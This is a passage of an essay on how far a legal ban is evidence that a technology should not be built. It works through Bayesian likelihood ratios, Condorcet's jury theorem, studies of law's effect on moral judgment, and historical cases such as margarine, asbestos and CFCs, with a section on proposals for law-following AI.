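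The jammer ban gives reasons in all three ways. It carries a warning and a fine, and officials also meant engineers to comply because the law required it. The inference from "illegal" to "probably should not be built" relies only on the warning, which can outlast the law. Suppose a court strikes down the ban on lasers because a minister signed it after a deadline. The penalty and any obligation to comply disappear, but the injury reports are as good as before. For the same reason, a Japanese ban on a device cannot bind a team in Brazil, but the team might still be wise to find out why Japan passed it.

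### Law as a guide for AI systems

AI researchers have recently begun to ask whether law could be a source of ethical guidance. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) proposes designing AI systems to follow legal rules and to borrow from law's methods of interpretation and its institutions. A system that markets a product, for example, would avoid fraudulent claims even if the law against fraud did not apply to it. The paper treats legal compliance as a minimum for other approaches to safety and ethics to build on.

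The paper attributes the advantages of its approach "primarily" to the public legitimacy of law and its institutions. In a democracy, lawmaking is supposed to be open and accountable to the public, whereas private companies now write most of the rules that shape how AI systems behave. The paper also makes some points about the quality of legal rules. Courts test them in real disputes, so they become more detailed over time, and lawmakers have methods for balancing competing interests. These points suggest that law is a richer and more usable source of rules than a company's short list of principles, but they are not an argument that what the law forbids is mostly bad.

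Legitimacy helps to settle who should decide when people disagree about values. The users of an AI system disagree about a great deal, and an elected legislature has a better claim to decide for them than the company that built the system. That could be a good reason to make the system follow even a mistaken law. The argument of Kolt and colleagues could therefore succeed even if most bans were mistakes, so it gives little support to the inference that a banned technology should not be built. Hurd takes nearly the opposite position, since she thinks majority support gives a law no moral standing of its own. The two positions still overlap somewhat, because public hearings and published reasons, which Kolt and colleagues value for accountability, also make it easier to check whether lawmakers were trying to find the right answer and had the facts to do it.

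Bad laws are a problem for the idea of a lower bound. Kolt and colleagues call legal compliance necessary, though not sufficient, for safe and ethical AI. They also say that a properly aligned system would not comply with laws that support slavery or genocide, and that breaking the law is sometimes desirable, as in some cases of civil disobedience. If so, compliance is more accurately called a default with exceptions than a necessity. They recognise that a system that chooses which laws to follow could weaken the rule of law, and they suggest international human rights law as a possible standard for cases where domestic law violates human rights. But a national statute may well be more democratic, since voters can usually replace their legislators more easily than they can change a treaty. The best reason to prefer human rights law in such a case is that it is more likely to be right.

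## How much a ban should change a builder's mind

Suppose the engineers designing the handheld laser read everything they can find about it and conclude that there is a 30% chance it should not be built. Then they learn that their country bans it. The ban is some evidence against the laser, so their estimate should rise, but they need to know by how much. At 35% they might check a few things again, while at 90% they should probably end the project.

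Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, can be used to calculate how much a ban should change a builder's mind. The figures below are illustrative because nobody has measured how often legislatures ban lasers that should be built.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

The rule is easiest to use with odds. If there is a 30% chance that the laser is bad, meaning that it should not be built, then there is a 70% chance that it is acceptable, and the odds are 3 to 7. The rule needs only one multiplication:

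odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Suppose lawmakers are six times as likely to ban a bad device as an acceptable one (a likelihood ratio of six). A ban then raises the probability that a device is bad from 30% (odds of 3 to 7) to 72% (18 to 7). If lawmakers are only 1.5 times as likely to ban a bad device as an acceptable one, a ban raises the probability to about 39% (4.5 to 7).

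Counting devices gives the same answers. Out of 100 devices like the laser, 30 are bad. If lawmakers ban 18 of the bad ones and 7 of the 70 acceptable ones, 72% of the 25 banned devices are bad. If less discerning lawmakers ban the same 18 bad devices along with 28 acceptable ones, only 39% of the banned devices are bad.

The four-step argument concludes that a system *probably* should not be built, so it needs a probability above 50%. The engineers started at 30%, so they need a likelihood ratio above about 2.3. Engineers who started at 5%, perhaps because they were designing a new kind of reading lamp, would need a ratio above 19. A ban with a ratio of six would raise their probability only to 24%. It would be good evidence, and they should look hard for whatever worried the lawmakers, but the lamp would still probably be fine to build.

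The ratio tends to depend most on how lawmakers treat acceptable devices. Lawmakers who ban 60% of bad devices and 10% of acceptable ones have a ratio of six. If they banned 90% of the bad ones instead, the ratio would rise to nine. If they still banned 60% of the bad ones but only 5% of the acceptable ones, it would rise to twelve. So the engineers should worry less about how many dangerous devices lawmakers have missed than about how many harmless ones they have banned, which can be learned only from the record of past bans. A country that bans only 6% of bad devices and 1% of acceptable ones also has a ratio of six, although the absence of a ban there is almost no evidence that a device is acceptable.

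A ban based only on the team's own safety report has a likelihood ratio close to one, because the regulator would probably have imposed it whether or not the report was right.

### Accurate bans that carry no information

There could be good reasons for most bans, as the second premise of the four-step argument requires, even if lawmakers had no judgment. Suppose that 80% of the cancer cures advertised by post are useless or harmful, and that lawmakers draw lots to choose which ones to ban. About 80% of their bans will fall on bad products. Someone who knows nothing else about a banned cure can correctly infer that it is probably bad, but they could infer the same about one that isn't banned.

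Suppose only 5% of new reading lamps are bad, and lawmakers are six times as likely to ban a bad lamp as a good one. About three quarters of the lamps they ban will be good, yet a ban still makes it almost five times as probable that a lamp is bad. The engineers should therefore compare the share of banned things that were bad with the share of bad things among similar ones that lawmakers left alone.

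### A legislature as a jury

A theorem the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785 suggests that a legislature can be fairly reliable even if its members know little about lasers, so a likelihood ratio of six may not be too generous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that the theorem concerns a vote between two answers, one of which is correct. It assumes that each voter has the same chance of being right, that this chance is above one half, and that voters are right or wrong independently of one another. Under these assumptions, the probability that the majority is right grows with the size of the group (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty.

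When voters judge independently and each is slightly more likely to be right than wrong, a single vote is weak evidence, but the majority view of a large group is much stronger. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 71% of the time in a group of seven and about 98% of the time in a group of 101.

Dharmapala and McAdams (2003) apply this to legislation in *The Condorcet Jury Theorem and the Expressive Function of Law*. They argue that a legislature can pool its members' private information and reach a better decision than any one of them would, so citizens can learn from a law even though the average legislator is no better informed than they are. On this account, their example of a public smoking ban could lead people to think that smoke is more dangerous than they had supposed, and to smoke less around others even without the threat of a fine.

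The argument is quite strong numerically. If 101 legislators are each right only 55% of the time, their majority is right about 84% of the time. A ban from that chamber would have a likelihood ratio of more than five, provided that the chamber judged bad and acceptable devices equally well. But the calculation assumes that the 101 legislators judge independently. If the members of the majority party all vote as their leader tells them, the chamber is only as reliable as the leader, and for a leader who is right 55% of the time the ratio is about 1.2. A ban would then raise the engineers' estimate from 30% to 34%. Dharmapala and McAdams also consider complications to the simple model, including strategic voting, lobbying and legislators who care more about the position they are seen to take than about the result.

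The meaning of "right 55% of the time" is also unclear. Edelman (2002), in *On Legal Interpretations of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, complains that legal scholars rarely explain such figures. He imagines a professor who has a two in three chance of voting correctly on whether to hire a candidate. This could mean that two thirds of the faculty would get this particular candidate right and we have no information that sets her apart from her colleagues, or that she has been right about two thirds of past candidates. The arithmetic is the same, but a high figure indicates an easy case on the first reading and a good judge on the second.

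Builders need the second reading because they want to know whether a lawmaker is a good judge of devices. On the first, Edelman points out, "right" could just mean whatever most voters would choose, and the theorem would then show only that a large sample reflects majority opinion. The difficulty with the second reading is that somebody has to choose which past cases to count. A legislature might be right about 80% of its traffic laws and 50% of its bans on new devices, and only the figure for bans is much use to builders.

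### Learning from the law of other states

Engineers can also look up the law in other countries. If two countries independently ban the laser and each ban has a ratio of six, the engineers can multiply the odds by six twice. The odds rise from 3:7 to 108:7, a probability of about 94%.

Eric Posner and Cass Sunstein, two American law professors, made the best-known case for this sort of reasoning. They were writing about courts that consult foreign law. In 2005, for example, the US Supreme Court referred to other countries' rejection of the death penalty for juvenile offenders when it held that penalty unconstitutional, and many American politicians and judges objected to the reference. Posner and Sunstein replied in *The Law of Other States* (2006) with Condorcet's theorem. If most states have reached the same answer, and each is more likely than not to be right, the answer is probably correct.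 They meant this to apply to lawmakers considering new statutes as well as to judges, and an engineer could use the same argument.

Posner and Sunstein set three conditions for treating other states' laws as evidence. Each state must base its judgment on its own information, the states must be similar in the relevant ways, and they must decide independently. Posner and Sunstein thought these conditions gave qualified support to American states' practice of referring to each other's laws, but they were less sure about the Supreme Court's use of foreign law.

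The first condition fails when a country bans a device without judging the device itself. A government that bans foreign lasers to protect a local manufacturer, or to retaliate in a trade dispute, may never have asked whether anyone should make them. Engineers should not count such a ban as evidence against building the device.

The second condition matters because the right answer can differ from place to place. A country whose cattle often carry tuberculosis may be right to ban vending machines for raw milk, while a neighbour that has rid its herds of the disease may be right to allow them. An engineer in the second country would be wrong to count the first country's ban as evidence against the machine. A ban on lasers is more informative in other countries, because eyes are the same everywhere.

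Independence is the hardest condition to meet. The EU's AI Act applies in 27 countries, but it came out of one negotiation, so it shouldn't be counted as 27 bans. Each government in the Chemical Weapons Convention chose to join, but most joined a text that others had written, and the treaty restricts trade in some chemicals with countries that stay out. The number of members therefore adds less to the evidence than it seems to.

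Countries' decisions may also not be independent even if the countries don't copy each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that people who never speak to each other can still make the same mistake because the same thing misled them. Ten regulators might each study the laser separately but all rely on one laboratory's estimate of how badly it hurts the eye. If that estimate has an 80% chance of pointing the right way, a majority of regulators who depend on it cannot be right much more than 80% of the time, even if there are a thousand of them. The encyclopedia concludes that groups become more reliable as they grow but never become infallible on almost any realistic question.

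### Rosenkranz's objection

In *Condorcet and the Constitution*, a response in the same journal, Nicholas Quinn Rosenkranz, another law professor, argues that Posner and Sunstein chose the wrong starting point. The theorem requires every juror to answer the same question, which suited Condorcet because he pictured people everywhere looking for the one correct answer about law and policy. According to Rosenkranz, the framers of the US Constitution rejected that picture. They divided power between two chambers of Congress, between the states and the federal government, and between judges and local juries, so that bodies with different perspectives would answer subtly different questions. He concludes that the Constitution rules out interpreting it by counting foreign governments.

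Posner and Sunstein replied in *On Learning from Others* (2007) that whether Condorcet influenced the framers does not settle whether his theorem gives courts a reason to treat foreign law as relevant information.

They are right about that, and an engineer, who isn't interpreting a constitution, has even less reason than a judge to care what the framers thought of Condorcet. But part of Rosenkranz's objection doesn't depend on history: countries that appear to have voted on the same question often have not. A website that tracks laws might list a ban on building the laser, an age limit for buying it and a licence for using it outdoors all under "banned", but only the first is about whether the laser should be built.

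### Seven countries and five bans

Suppose the engineers find seven comparable countries that have considered banning the laser, and that five banned it and two decided not to. Each country is right 60% of the time, whether the device is bad or acceptable. A ban from one country therefore has a likelihood ratio of 60 to 40, or 1.5, the same as for the weaker ban in the first example. Each ban multiplies the odds that the laser is bad by 1.5, and each decision not to ban divides them by 1.5.

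Two of the bans cancel the two refusals, leaving three. The combined ratio is 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or 3.375, which raises the 30% to about 59%. List (2004) proves the general result in *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin*. Under Condorcet's assumptions, the strength of a vote as evidence depends on how reliable each voter is and on the difference in votes between the two sides. The total number of voters and the percentage in the majority make no further difference. So a jury of 1,000 that votes 507 to 493 to convict gives slightly better evidence of guilt than a jury of 12 that votes unanimously, because its margin is 14 votes rather than 12.

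This holds only if the countries judged independently. Suppose the five bans all go back to one country, and the other four copied its statute without looking into lasers and would have copied whatever it decided. There is now one real judgment in favour of a ban and two against. The combined ratio is 1.5 divided by 1.5 twice, or about 0.67, and the 30% falls to about 22%. The engineers see the same five bans on their list in both cases, but in one case they should be more worried about the laser than before, and in the other slightly less. Real cases will often fall somewhere in between:

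| Independent judgments behind the five bans | Chance that the laser should not be built |
|---|---|
| 5 | 59% |
| 4 | 49% |
| 3 | 39% |
| 2 | 30% |
| 1 | 22% |

The engineers can often find out which row they are in. Statutes with identical wording probably have a common source, while a country that held its own hearings or measured the beam itself probably made its own judgment. A country that copied a neighbour's law still adds some evidence if it examined the law first and would have rejected it had the injury figures looked wrong.

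Even careful lawmakers can copy each other. Suppose countries decide one after another, starting with no view either way, and each has private evidence that points in the right direction 60% of the time. The first two ban the laser because of their own evidence. The third has evidence that favours the laser, but it reasonably assumes that there was evidence behind each of the two bans and concludes that it is outnumbered, so it bans the laser too. Every later country is in the same position. A hundred bans could then carry no more information than the first two. If lawmakers everywhere took Posner and Sunstein's advice and learned from each other's laws, each new law would be less useful to anyone trying to learn from it.

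Complete agreement can therefore be worse evidence than a split. Marginal Revolution's *Informative jury disagreement* (2025) quotes the abstract of an article that argues this about criminal juries. A dissenting vote is direct evidence of innocence, but it also suggests that the jurors were not following one another, which makes the votes to convict stronger evidence of guilt. Suppose the engineers think there is an even chance that six of the seven countries followed the first. If all seven ban the laser, the probability that it is bad rises from 30% to only about 40%, because copying would also produce a unanimous result. If five ban it and two refuse, the six cannot all have followed the first, and the probability rises to 59%. If the engineers knew that all seven had decided independently, seven bans would raise it to 88%.

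The two refusals show only that not everybody copied. The five countries with bans may still not have judged independently, as happened in the case that ended at 22%, so the engineers still need to look at where the statutes came from.

The other assumption to check is that countries are as likely to be right about bad devices as about acceptable ones. List shows that his result fails without it. Suppose each country bans 90% of bad lasers but also 45% of acceptable ones, so it is right more often than not about both kinds. A ban from such a country only doubles the odds that a laser is bad, while a refusal to ban divides them by 5.5, because a country this cautious seldom lets a bad laser through. Five bans and two refusals then almost cancel, and the engineers end at 31%, about where they started.

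### Whether public disapproval is separate evidence

Public disapproval of a banned technology is weaker evidence against it if the ban caused some of the disapproval. Suppose a ban has raised engineers' probability that their laser is bad to 72%, and they then learn that most people disapprove of it. If the public is twice as likely to disapprove of a bad device as of an acceptable one, whatever the law is, the probability rises to 84%. But if people tend to turn against anything illegal, they might disapprove of 90% of bad devices and 75% of acceptable ones after a ban. The ratio is then only 1.2, and the probability rises to about 76%.

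Four experiments suggest that the law affects what people think is wrong. Kara-Yakoubian (2026) describes them in *Breaking the law makes people seem less moral*. She ran them in Canada with Jonathan Fugelsang and Alexander Walker, with 1,053 participants in total. Participants read ten short stories set in invented countries, in which someone did something such as burning a national flag, hunting deer or abandoning a shopping cart. The researchers described the same act as illegal in some versions and as "not illegal" in others. In all four experiments, participants rated an act as more wrong when it was illegal, and thought worse of the person who did it.

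The effect persisted when the story made clear that the person had broken the law unintentionally, although participants judged deliberate lawbreaking most harshly. In the third experiment, it persisted whether the law came from an elected government or from a totalitarian one in which citizens had no say. In the fourth, participants also learned what local people thought of the act. Legality mattered most when the law and local opinion agreed, and had no significant effect when they conflicted. In three of the four experiments, the effect was larger for participants who thought respect for authority was morally important.

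An earlier version of the research, *Between Law and Conscience*, reported three experiments with 1,226 participants and proposed that people use legality as a mental shortcut when they judge an act. If so, the participants were making something very like the inference from "illegal" to "probably should not be done". The experiments show that people reason this way, but not that they are right to. The researchers invented the countries and chose which acts to call illegal, so there were no real lawmakers who might have studied deer hunting before deciding whether to ban it.

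The result for totalitarian governments may be only partly an error, even though such governments care less about the public good and hear less criticism. A dictatorship that bans burning the flag is probably protecting itself, but one that bans abandoning shopping carts probably has the same reason as a democracy. A sensible person would discount the first ban heavily and the second hardly at all. The overall finding that the effect persisted doesn't show whether participants made this distinction.

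In *Law and Norms*, Lane, Nosenzo and Sonderegger (2023) asked about 7,000 people in Britain, the United States and China to rate actions on either side of real numerical legal limits, and found that laws can change social norms. In many places, for example, it is illegal to drive with a blood alcohol level of 0.08% or more. Drivers at 0.079% and 0.081% are about equally drunk, so if people disapprove much more of the second, the law must be the cause.

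They explain this by saying that people care whether others think them considerate, and someone who goes over a legal limit looks less considerate than someone who stays just under it. If this is right, some of the public's disapproval of people who use an illegal laser is a judgment about the kind of person who ignores the law, and is not evidence about the laser. However, an earlier study by Lane and Nosenzo (2019), with about 800 participants in Britain and China, found that laws influence norms often but not always, and more in some situations than in others.

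Courts influence people's moral judgments too. Zeev-Wolf and Mentovich (2022), in *The influence of the legislative and judicial branches on moral judgment*, asked people to rate ethically dubious behaviour that either a legislature or a court had allowed or forbidden. Participants thought the behaviour more moral when the law permitted it. The two institutions had about the same influence, mainly by changing what participants thought the prevailing norms were. When the legislature and the court disagreed, each had less influence, which is roughly how someone should respond to two advisers who contradict each other.

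Other results are harder to defend as good reasoning. In the four studies of *Law and moral order* (2018), participants judged questionable conduct more leniently when prosecutors closed the case or a court acquitted the defendant than when the defendant was indicted or convicted. An indictment had about the same effect as a conviction, even though it is only an accusation. The legal outcome also influenced participants who did not regard the legal system as legitimate. Someone who considers a court illegitimate because it is corrupt should give its verdicts little weight when judging right and wrong.

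None of these experiments tested views on building a technology, and engineers' views on lasers might be harder to sway than students' views on shopping carts. Still, the experiments are a good reason not to count a ban and the disapproval that follows it as two independent pieces of evidence.

Looking at opinions people held before the ban helps, but legislatures often ban things because the public already dislikes them, so the ban may only reflect the public's opinion. *Law, Psychology & Morality* describes the difficulty of showing whether the law or the attitudes came first as a chicken-and-egg problem. Americans might discriminate less at work because a civil rights law penalises it, or Congress might have passed the law because attitudes were already changing. Either way, the ban and public opinion together give the engineers less than two full pieces of evidence. Nadler (2017) doubts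 that anyone can readily separate people's norms and values from the demands of the law they live under.

Some disapproval of a technology depends less on the law than the rest. Many people don't know that phone jammers are illegal, and if they object to one in a theatre because somebody might need an ambulance, they have arrived at the FCC's reason for the ban on their own. Opinion in a country where the device is legal is also useful evidence, as is opposition to the law at home. Bilz and Nadler discuss the backlash that can follow when a law and a community's attitudes diverge. People who defend a banned device are not taking their view from the ban, although the manufacturer may have influenced them.

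The engineers' own sense that the laser is wrong raises the same difficulty, because it may have come from the law. They would do better to write down their 30% before looking up whether the laser is legal. If they already know, they can ask a colleague who doesn't for an estimate.

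## How well past laws against technologies have judged

The likelihood ratios in the laser example were invented. To estimate real ones, researchers would have to take a large set of technologies, judge which ones lawmakers should have allowed, and count how many of those were banned anyway. No such study seems to exist. The closest is a review of cases in which someone accused a government of acting against a nonexistent danger.

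### Eighty-eight alleged mistakes

The review came out of a dispute about the precautionary principle, the idea that governments may act against a possible danger before scientists have proved it. Critics say the principle leads governments to regulate harmless things. In *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) collected 88 cases in which someone claimed this had happened. Hansen and Tickner give a longer account in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, part of a report from the European Environment Agency, an EU body.

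The researchers searched for phrases such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", and interviewed people from universities, companies, campaign groups and think tanks. Most of the cases came from four works, including *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times*, in which the American Council on Science and Health, an advocacy group, blames many scares on environmental and consumer organisations and the mass media. The researchers then compared each claim with scientific reviews, starting with those of international bodies such as the World Health Organization.

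A case counted as a false positive only if regulators had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least 67% confidence that the activity did not pose that risk. Bans, restrictions and labels counted as action, but a decision to do more research did not. Four of the 88 cases met both conditions, and the other 84 fell into five groups.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain, which damaged mountain forests in the eastern United States |
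| The evidence was still uncertain | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| Regulators never acted | 11 | The supposed link between the MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only some of the risks | 7 | Nuclear power, where critics left out radioactive waste |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in bacon, which can form carcinogens but prevent botulism |
| False positive | 4 | Saccharin |

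The best known of the four false positives began in January 1976, when twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a flu resembling the strain that had killed at least 40 million people in 1918 and 1919. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country, but the epidemic never came. About 40 million people were vaccinated before officials suspended the programme, because vaccinated people were developing Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, at several times the usual rate.

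Southern corn leaf blight, a fungal disease, badly damaged American maize in 1970. The Department of Agriculture expected a repeat and called for extra planting in 1971, but the disease did much less harm that year, probably because the weather was different. Saccharin, an artificial sweetener, caused bladder cancer in rats, so in 1977 the United States required a warning label. Most scientists now think that it does not do so in people.

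The last case is food irradiation, which uses radiation to kill bacteria and insects. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) withdrew its permission for irradiated bacon in 1968, after studies in which animals that ate irradiated food had fewer surviving offspring. In 1981 the WHO concluded that food treated with low or moderate doses was safe to eat, and the FDA began approving new uses in 1983.

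Only the irradiation case resembles a ban on a technology. The decisions about swine flu and corn blight were to do more of something, and saccharin stayed on sale.

### Why four in 88 is not the error rate of bans

Hansen and Tickner conclude that false positives are "few and far between". Their list of 88 cases included only those where someone had alleged a mistake, so the four they confirmed, less than 5%, are a share of the allegations and not of all bans. Suppose governments made 1,000 health and environmental rules in the same period. If critics noticed every mistake, the error rate would be 0.4%, and if they noticed one in twenty, it would be 8%.

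In 11 of the 88 cases regulators did nothing, so those cases could not have been mistaken regulations. The 32 uncertain cases matter more, because among the 64 cases in which the risk was real, uncertain or absent, false positives make up 6% if all the uncertain risks are real and 56% if none are.

The range may be wider still. In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) welcomes the attempt to count mistakes but says that Hansen and colleagues labelled many highly uncertain risks as real when nobody had demonstrated any harm. He objects, for example, that they took regulators' deliberately cautious upper estimates for true values and treated an assumption that children swallow contaminated soil as evidence that dioxin's feared risks were real. He argues that such rules can classify even a non-existent risk as real.

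Cox's criticism makes the count less informative. If half of the 28 "real" risks belong with the uncertain ones, the top of the range rises from 56% to 78%. The criticism does not turn any of these cases into false positives, because a risk that nobody has demonstrated may still exist. It also does not apply to some of the 28, including the effect of second-hand smoke on lung cancer. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort the cases differently, but they are confident that there are few genuine false positives.

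The definition of a false positive also leaves out mistaken bans on products whose benefits outweigh their real risks. Hansen and Tickner put the insecticide DDT among the real risks, so restrictions on it don't count as false positives. Some critics complain that these restrictions let malaria return, and they could be right, because a country where malaria kills many children might have good reason to spray DDT inside houses.

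The count might also be too low because researchers need evidence that a product is harmless to show that regulating it was needless, and a ban can prevent people from gathering that evidence. Hansen and Tickner reply that regulation often prompts research, and that saccharin and irradiated food are among the most tested hazards ever. But both products were in use before regulators acted, and had supporters with a reason to pay for tests. A device that lawmakers ban before anyone has built it may have no such supporters.

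The review still shows that an accusation that something was over-regulated is weak evidence that it was. The European Environment Agency had earlier invited industry representatives to send examples of needless precaution, and received no suitable ones.

A smaller study avoids the problem of starting from complaints. Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms* reviews a book in which the sociologist Allan Mazur looked back at 31 public controversies over health and technology between 1948 and 1971. An earlier researcher had collected them before anyone could be sure which fears were justified. Mazur judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 invalid. He studied warnings rather than laws, but a legislature that had responded to each of these warnings with a ban would have been wrong about the danger 42% of the time.

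Mazur also found that warnings from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution were true more often than warnings from government officials or citizen groups. The amount of publicity a warning received did not indicate whether it was true. Engineers can apply this finding to a ban by tracing it back to the source of the first report of the danger.

### Dickinson's history of panics

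The law professor Gregory Dickinson is much more critical of past laws against technologies. His *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that societies marvel at a new technology, then fear it, and then pass laws against it. The Catholic Church at first called the printing press a "divine art". Once Protestants began using it, the Church required papal permission for new books and drew up an index of forbidden ones. The English Crown licensed printers and had censors read books before publication, and offenders risked prison or mutilation.

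In 1899 a Brooklyn newspaper warned that magazines were spreading a "brain-rot contagion" that would leave millions unable to concentrate. Dickinson explains such episodes as moral panics, the sociologist Stanley Cohen's term for periods when the public and the media exaggerate a threat to social values and demand controls. Elevators frightened people too. A New York department store installed one for passengers in 1857 but removed it because customers would not use it. Many states later barred anyone under 18 from operating an elevator that moved faster than 200 feet a minute, just over two miles an hour. Minnesota required licensed operators, but only in cities of more than 50,000 people.

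Dickinson gives two reasons why such laws go wrong. Organised groups influence the rules in their own favour, as when elevator operators in St. Paul, Minnesota, formed a union and planned to campaign against unlicensed competitors. Rules can also favour large companies by being expensive to follow. When Mississippi required social media companies to check users' ages, the small network Bluesky stopped operating in the state.

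Dickinson's other reason is that lawmakers lack the necessary knowledge. To regulate self-driving cars well, they would need to understand the sensors and software, and how much risk people in each town will accept for convenience. He takes this argument from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who held that such knowledge is scattered among millions of people and that nobody can collect it. Dickinson points out that researchers still disagree about whether moderate drinking is bad for people, after at least a century of interest in the question.

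Dickinson's history is weaker evidence about bans than it looks. Nobody banned magazines or elevators. Dickinson grants that early elevators were dangerous, and some of the laws required safety clutches and automatic doors, which seem sensible. The laws on printing are the closest to a ban, but rulers who censor their critics are protecting themselves, and people could have seen that at the time. Dickinson also chose technologies that turned out well. Including thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, would make public fear look wiser.

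The point about knowledge is more persuasive, particularly about benefits. Lawmakers can learn that a device injures people more easily than they can learn what its future users would have done with it. If a product stays on sale, people show what it is worth to them by buying it, and a ban prevents this. But sales do not measure harm to people who are not customers. Theatres might buy many phone jammers, and their purchases would not show how much the jammers hindered the fire brigade. Dickinson's argument is therefore a better reason to doubt bans that protect users from their own choices than to doubt bans that protect everybody else.

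He also does not distrust all law. He thinks the general rules against fraud, negligence and theft already cover most new technologies. A builder who accepts his whole argument should still take it seriously when a device is illegal because it defrauds people.

### Margarine

The clearest example of a ban that served a rival industry is the one on margarine, a cheap substitute for butter that dates from 1869. This example is missing from the list of 88, perhaps because the researchers were looking mainly for health scares. Dupré (1999), in *If It's Yellow, It Must Be Butter*, writes that governments around the world treated no other food as harshly as margarine. Seven American states prohibited making and selling it by the mid-1880s, according to the Georgia Public Policy Foundation's *The Bitter Battle Over Bogus Butter*. In 1886 Congress added a tax of two cents a pound and an annual licence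 fee of $600 for manufacturers. 99% Invisible's *I Can’t Believe It’s Pink Margarine* describes how supporters of the dairy industry spread false stories about what margarine contained.

Canada banned margarine in 1886. According to the University of Alberta Library's *Oleomargarine and its Relation to Canadian Economics*, it lifted the ban during the First World War, when butter was scarce, and restored it in 1923, largely because of the dairy lobby's arguments. One brochure of the time cited a study at a New York orphanage in which children who ate margarine instead of butter lost weight. The brochure also cited new research on vitamin A, which butter contains and much margarine then lacked. This complaint was fair, but manufacturers could add the vitamin, and later did.

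In December 1948, the Supreme Court of Canada's *Reference re Validity of Section 5 (a) Dairy Industry Act* (1949) ended the ban on making and selling margarine. Justice Ivan Rand looked for a public injury that the ban prevented, and concluded that its real purpose was to protect the dairy industry from competition. The court held that the federal parliament had no power to impose this ban, but it let the ban on imports stand. The judges were deciding which level of government could regulate margarine, and did not rule on whether people should eat it.

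Many twentieth-century brands of margarine contained trans fats, which cause heart disease and which several countries now restrict. This does not vindicate the old bans. Nobody in 1886 knew about trans fats, and the margarine of the time was mostly beef fat, so it was luck that lawmakers had banned a product later found to be harmful.

### Asbestos and the ozone layer

The European Environment Agency's first volume of case studies, published in 2001, contained only mistakes of the opposite kind, in which governments had early warnings and did not act on them. Asbestos is the best-known example. A British factory inspector reported the harmful effects of asbestos dust in 1898, but Britain did not ban the last type in common use until 1999.

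Hansen and Tickner suggest several reasons for such delays. Once an agency acknowledges a danger, the public expects it to act and may blame it for not acting sooner. Remedies often conflict with economic interests, and the industry may accuse the agency of hysteria. Courts and cost-benefit rules add further obstacles.

If they are right, these obstacles make an agency's bans better evidence, since a weak case would seldom get past them. Britain's 1999 ban on asbestos, for example, was strong evidence that asbestos was dangerous. The same obstacles make the absence of a ban poor evidence of safety. Asbestos was just as dangerous in 1930, when Britain had not banned it. Neither conclusion applies to a legislature that passes a law within weeks of a frightening news story.

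Lawmakers judged well when they banned chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were popular in refrigerators and spray cans because they do not burn and are barely toxic. An engineer testing a spray can would have found nothing wrong with them. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which would destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Two years later, governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, a treaty that limits the production and use of these chemicals. Every member of the United Nations has since joined it.

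Ozone appears on the list of 88 because a 1994 book claimed the danger was exaggerated, but Hansen and Tickner classify it as a real risk. Later measurements support their classification. Chlorine in the upper atmosphere has fallen since the 1990s, and according to the United Nations' 2022 scientific assessment, the ozone layer over most of the world is expected to return to its 1980 level by about 2040. Other chemicals replaced CFCs in almost every use, so the cost of phasing them out was modest.

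### What makes a ban better evidence

Margarine and CFCs both became illegal to make, but only the CFC ban would have been a good guide for someone deciding whether to make the product. People at the time could have seen much of the difference between the two bans.

When judging a ban, it helps to ask whether others can test the harm lawmakers described and whether the rule would reduce it. Canada's 1886 ban on margarine declared butter substitutes injurious to health but did not say how, while the case against CFCs described a chemical reaction that other scientists could test. Some governments allowed margarine but forbade makers to colour it yellow. This could not make it healthier, though it might stop grocers from passing it off as butter. New Hampshire required sellers to dye it pink, until the US Supreme Court struck down the law in 1898. Labels would have prevented fraud, so the pink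 dye was most likely meant to put people off.

A builder should give more weight to an expert report that sets out the objections and answers them than to a unanimous vote. President Ford met leading flu experts before he announced the vaccination programme, and they supported it unanimously, but many of them felt that he had already decided. One member of an official advisory committee had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic, but the minutes show no real discussion of the idea.

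A law is better evidence when lawmakers have recently reviewed the science behind it. In 1982 a food engineer could have concluded from American law that irradiation was unsafe, although the WHO had found otherwise the year before. The FDA's caution in 1968 was reasonable, but by 1982 its policy was out of date. The Montreal Protocol requires its members to reassess their controls at least every four years, and they have used the results to set earlier dates for ending production. The European Commission's guidance says that governments should review precautionary measures as new data arrive, but Garnett and Parsons (2017), in *Multi-Case Review of the Application of the Precautionary Principle*, examined 15 EU laws and court decisions and found that legislation did not follow the guidance consistently.

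Dairy farmers campaigned for the margarine laws and gained from them, which is a good reason to doubt that the laws were about health. But somebody gains from almost every ban. DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, resisted controls for years, then supported an international limit in 1986, when it could hope to sell the substitutes. The scientific case against CFCs did not come from DuPont, which had disputed it for a decade. A builder should be wary of a ban when the evidence for it comes mainly from the people who profit from it.

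Agreement between countries is better evidence that a restriction is justified when they did not copy each other and had no other shared motive. Denmark restricted margarine in 1885, Britain in 1887 and the Netherlands in 1889, but the British law drew on the Danish one and the Dutch law drew on the British. All three countries also had dairy farmers who feared the competition, so they might have agreed even without copying. The United States and the Soviet Union had little in common politically in 1987, and both made CFCs, but both signed the Montreal Protocol. Their agreement is better evidence because it is hard to think of a shared interest, other than protecting the ozone layer, that would explain it.

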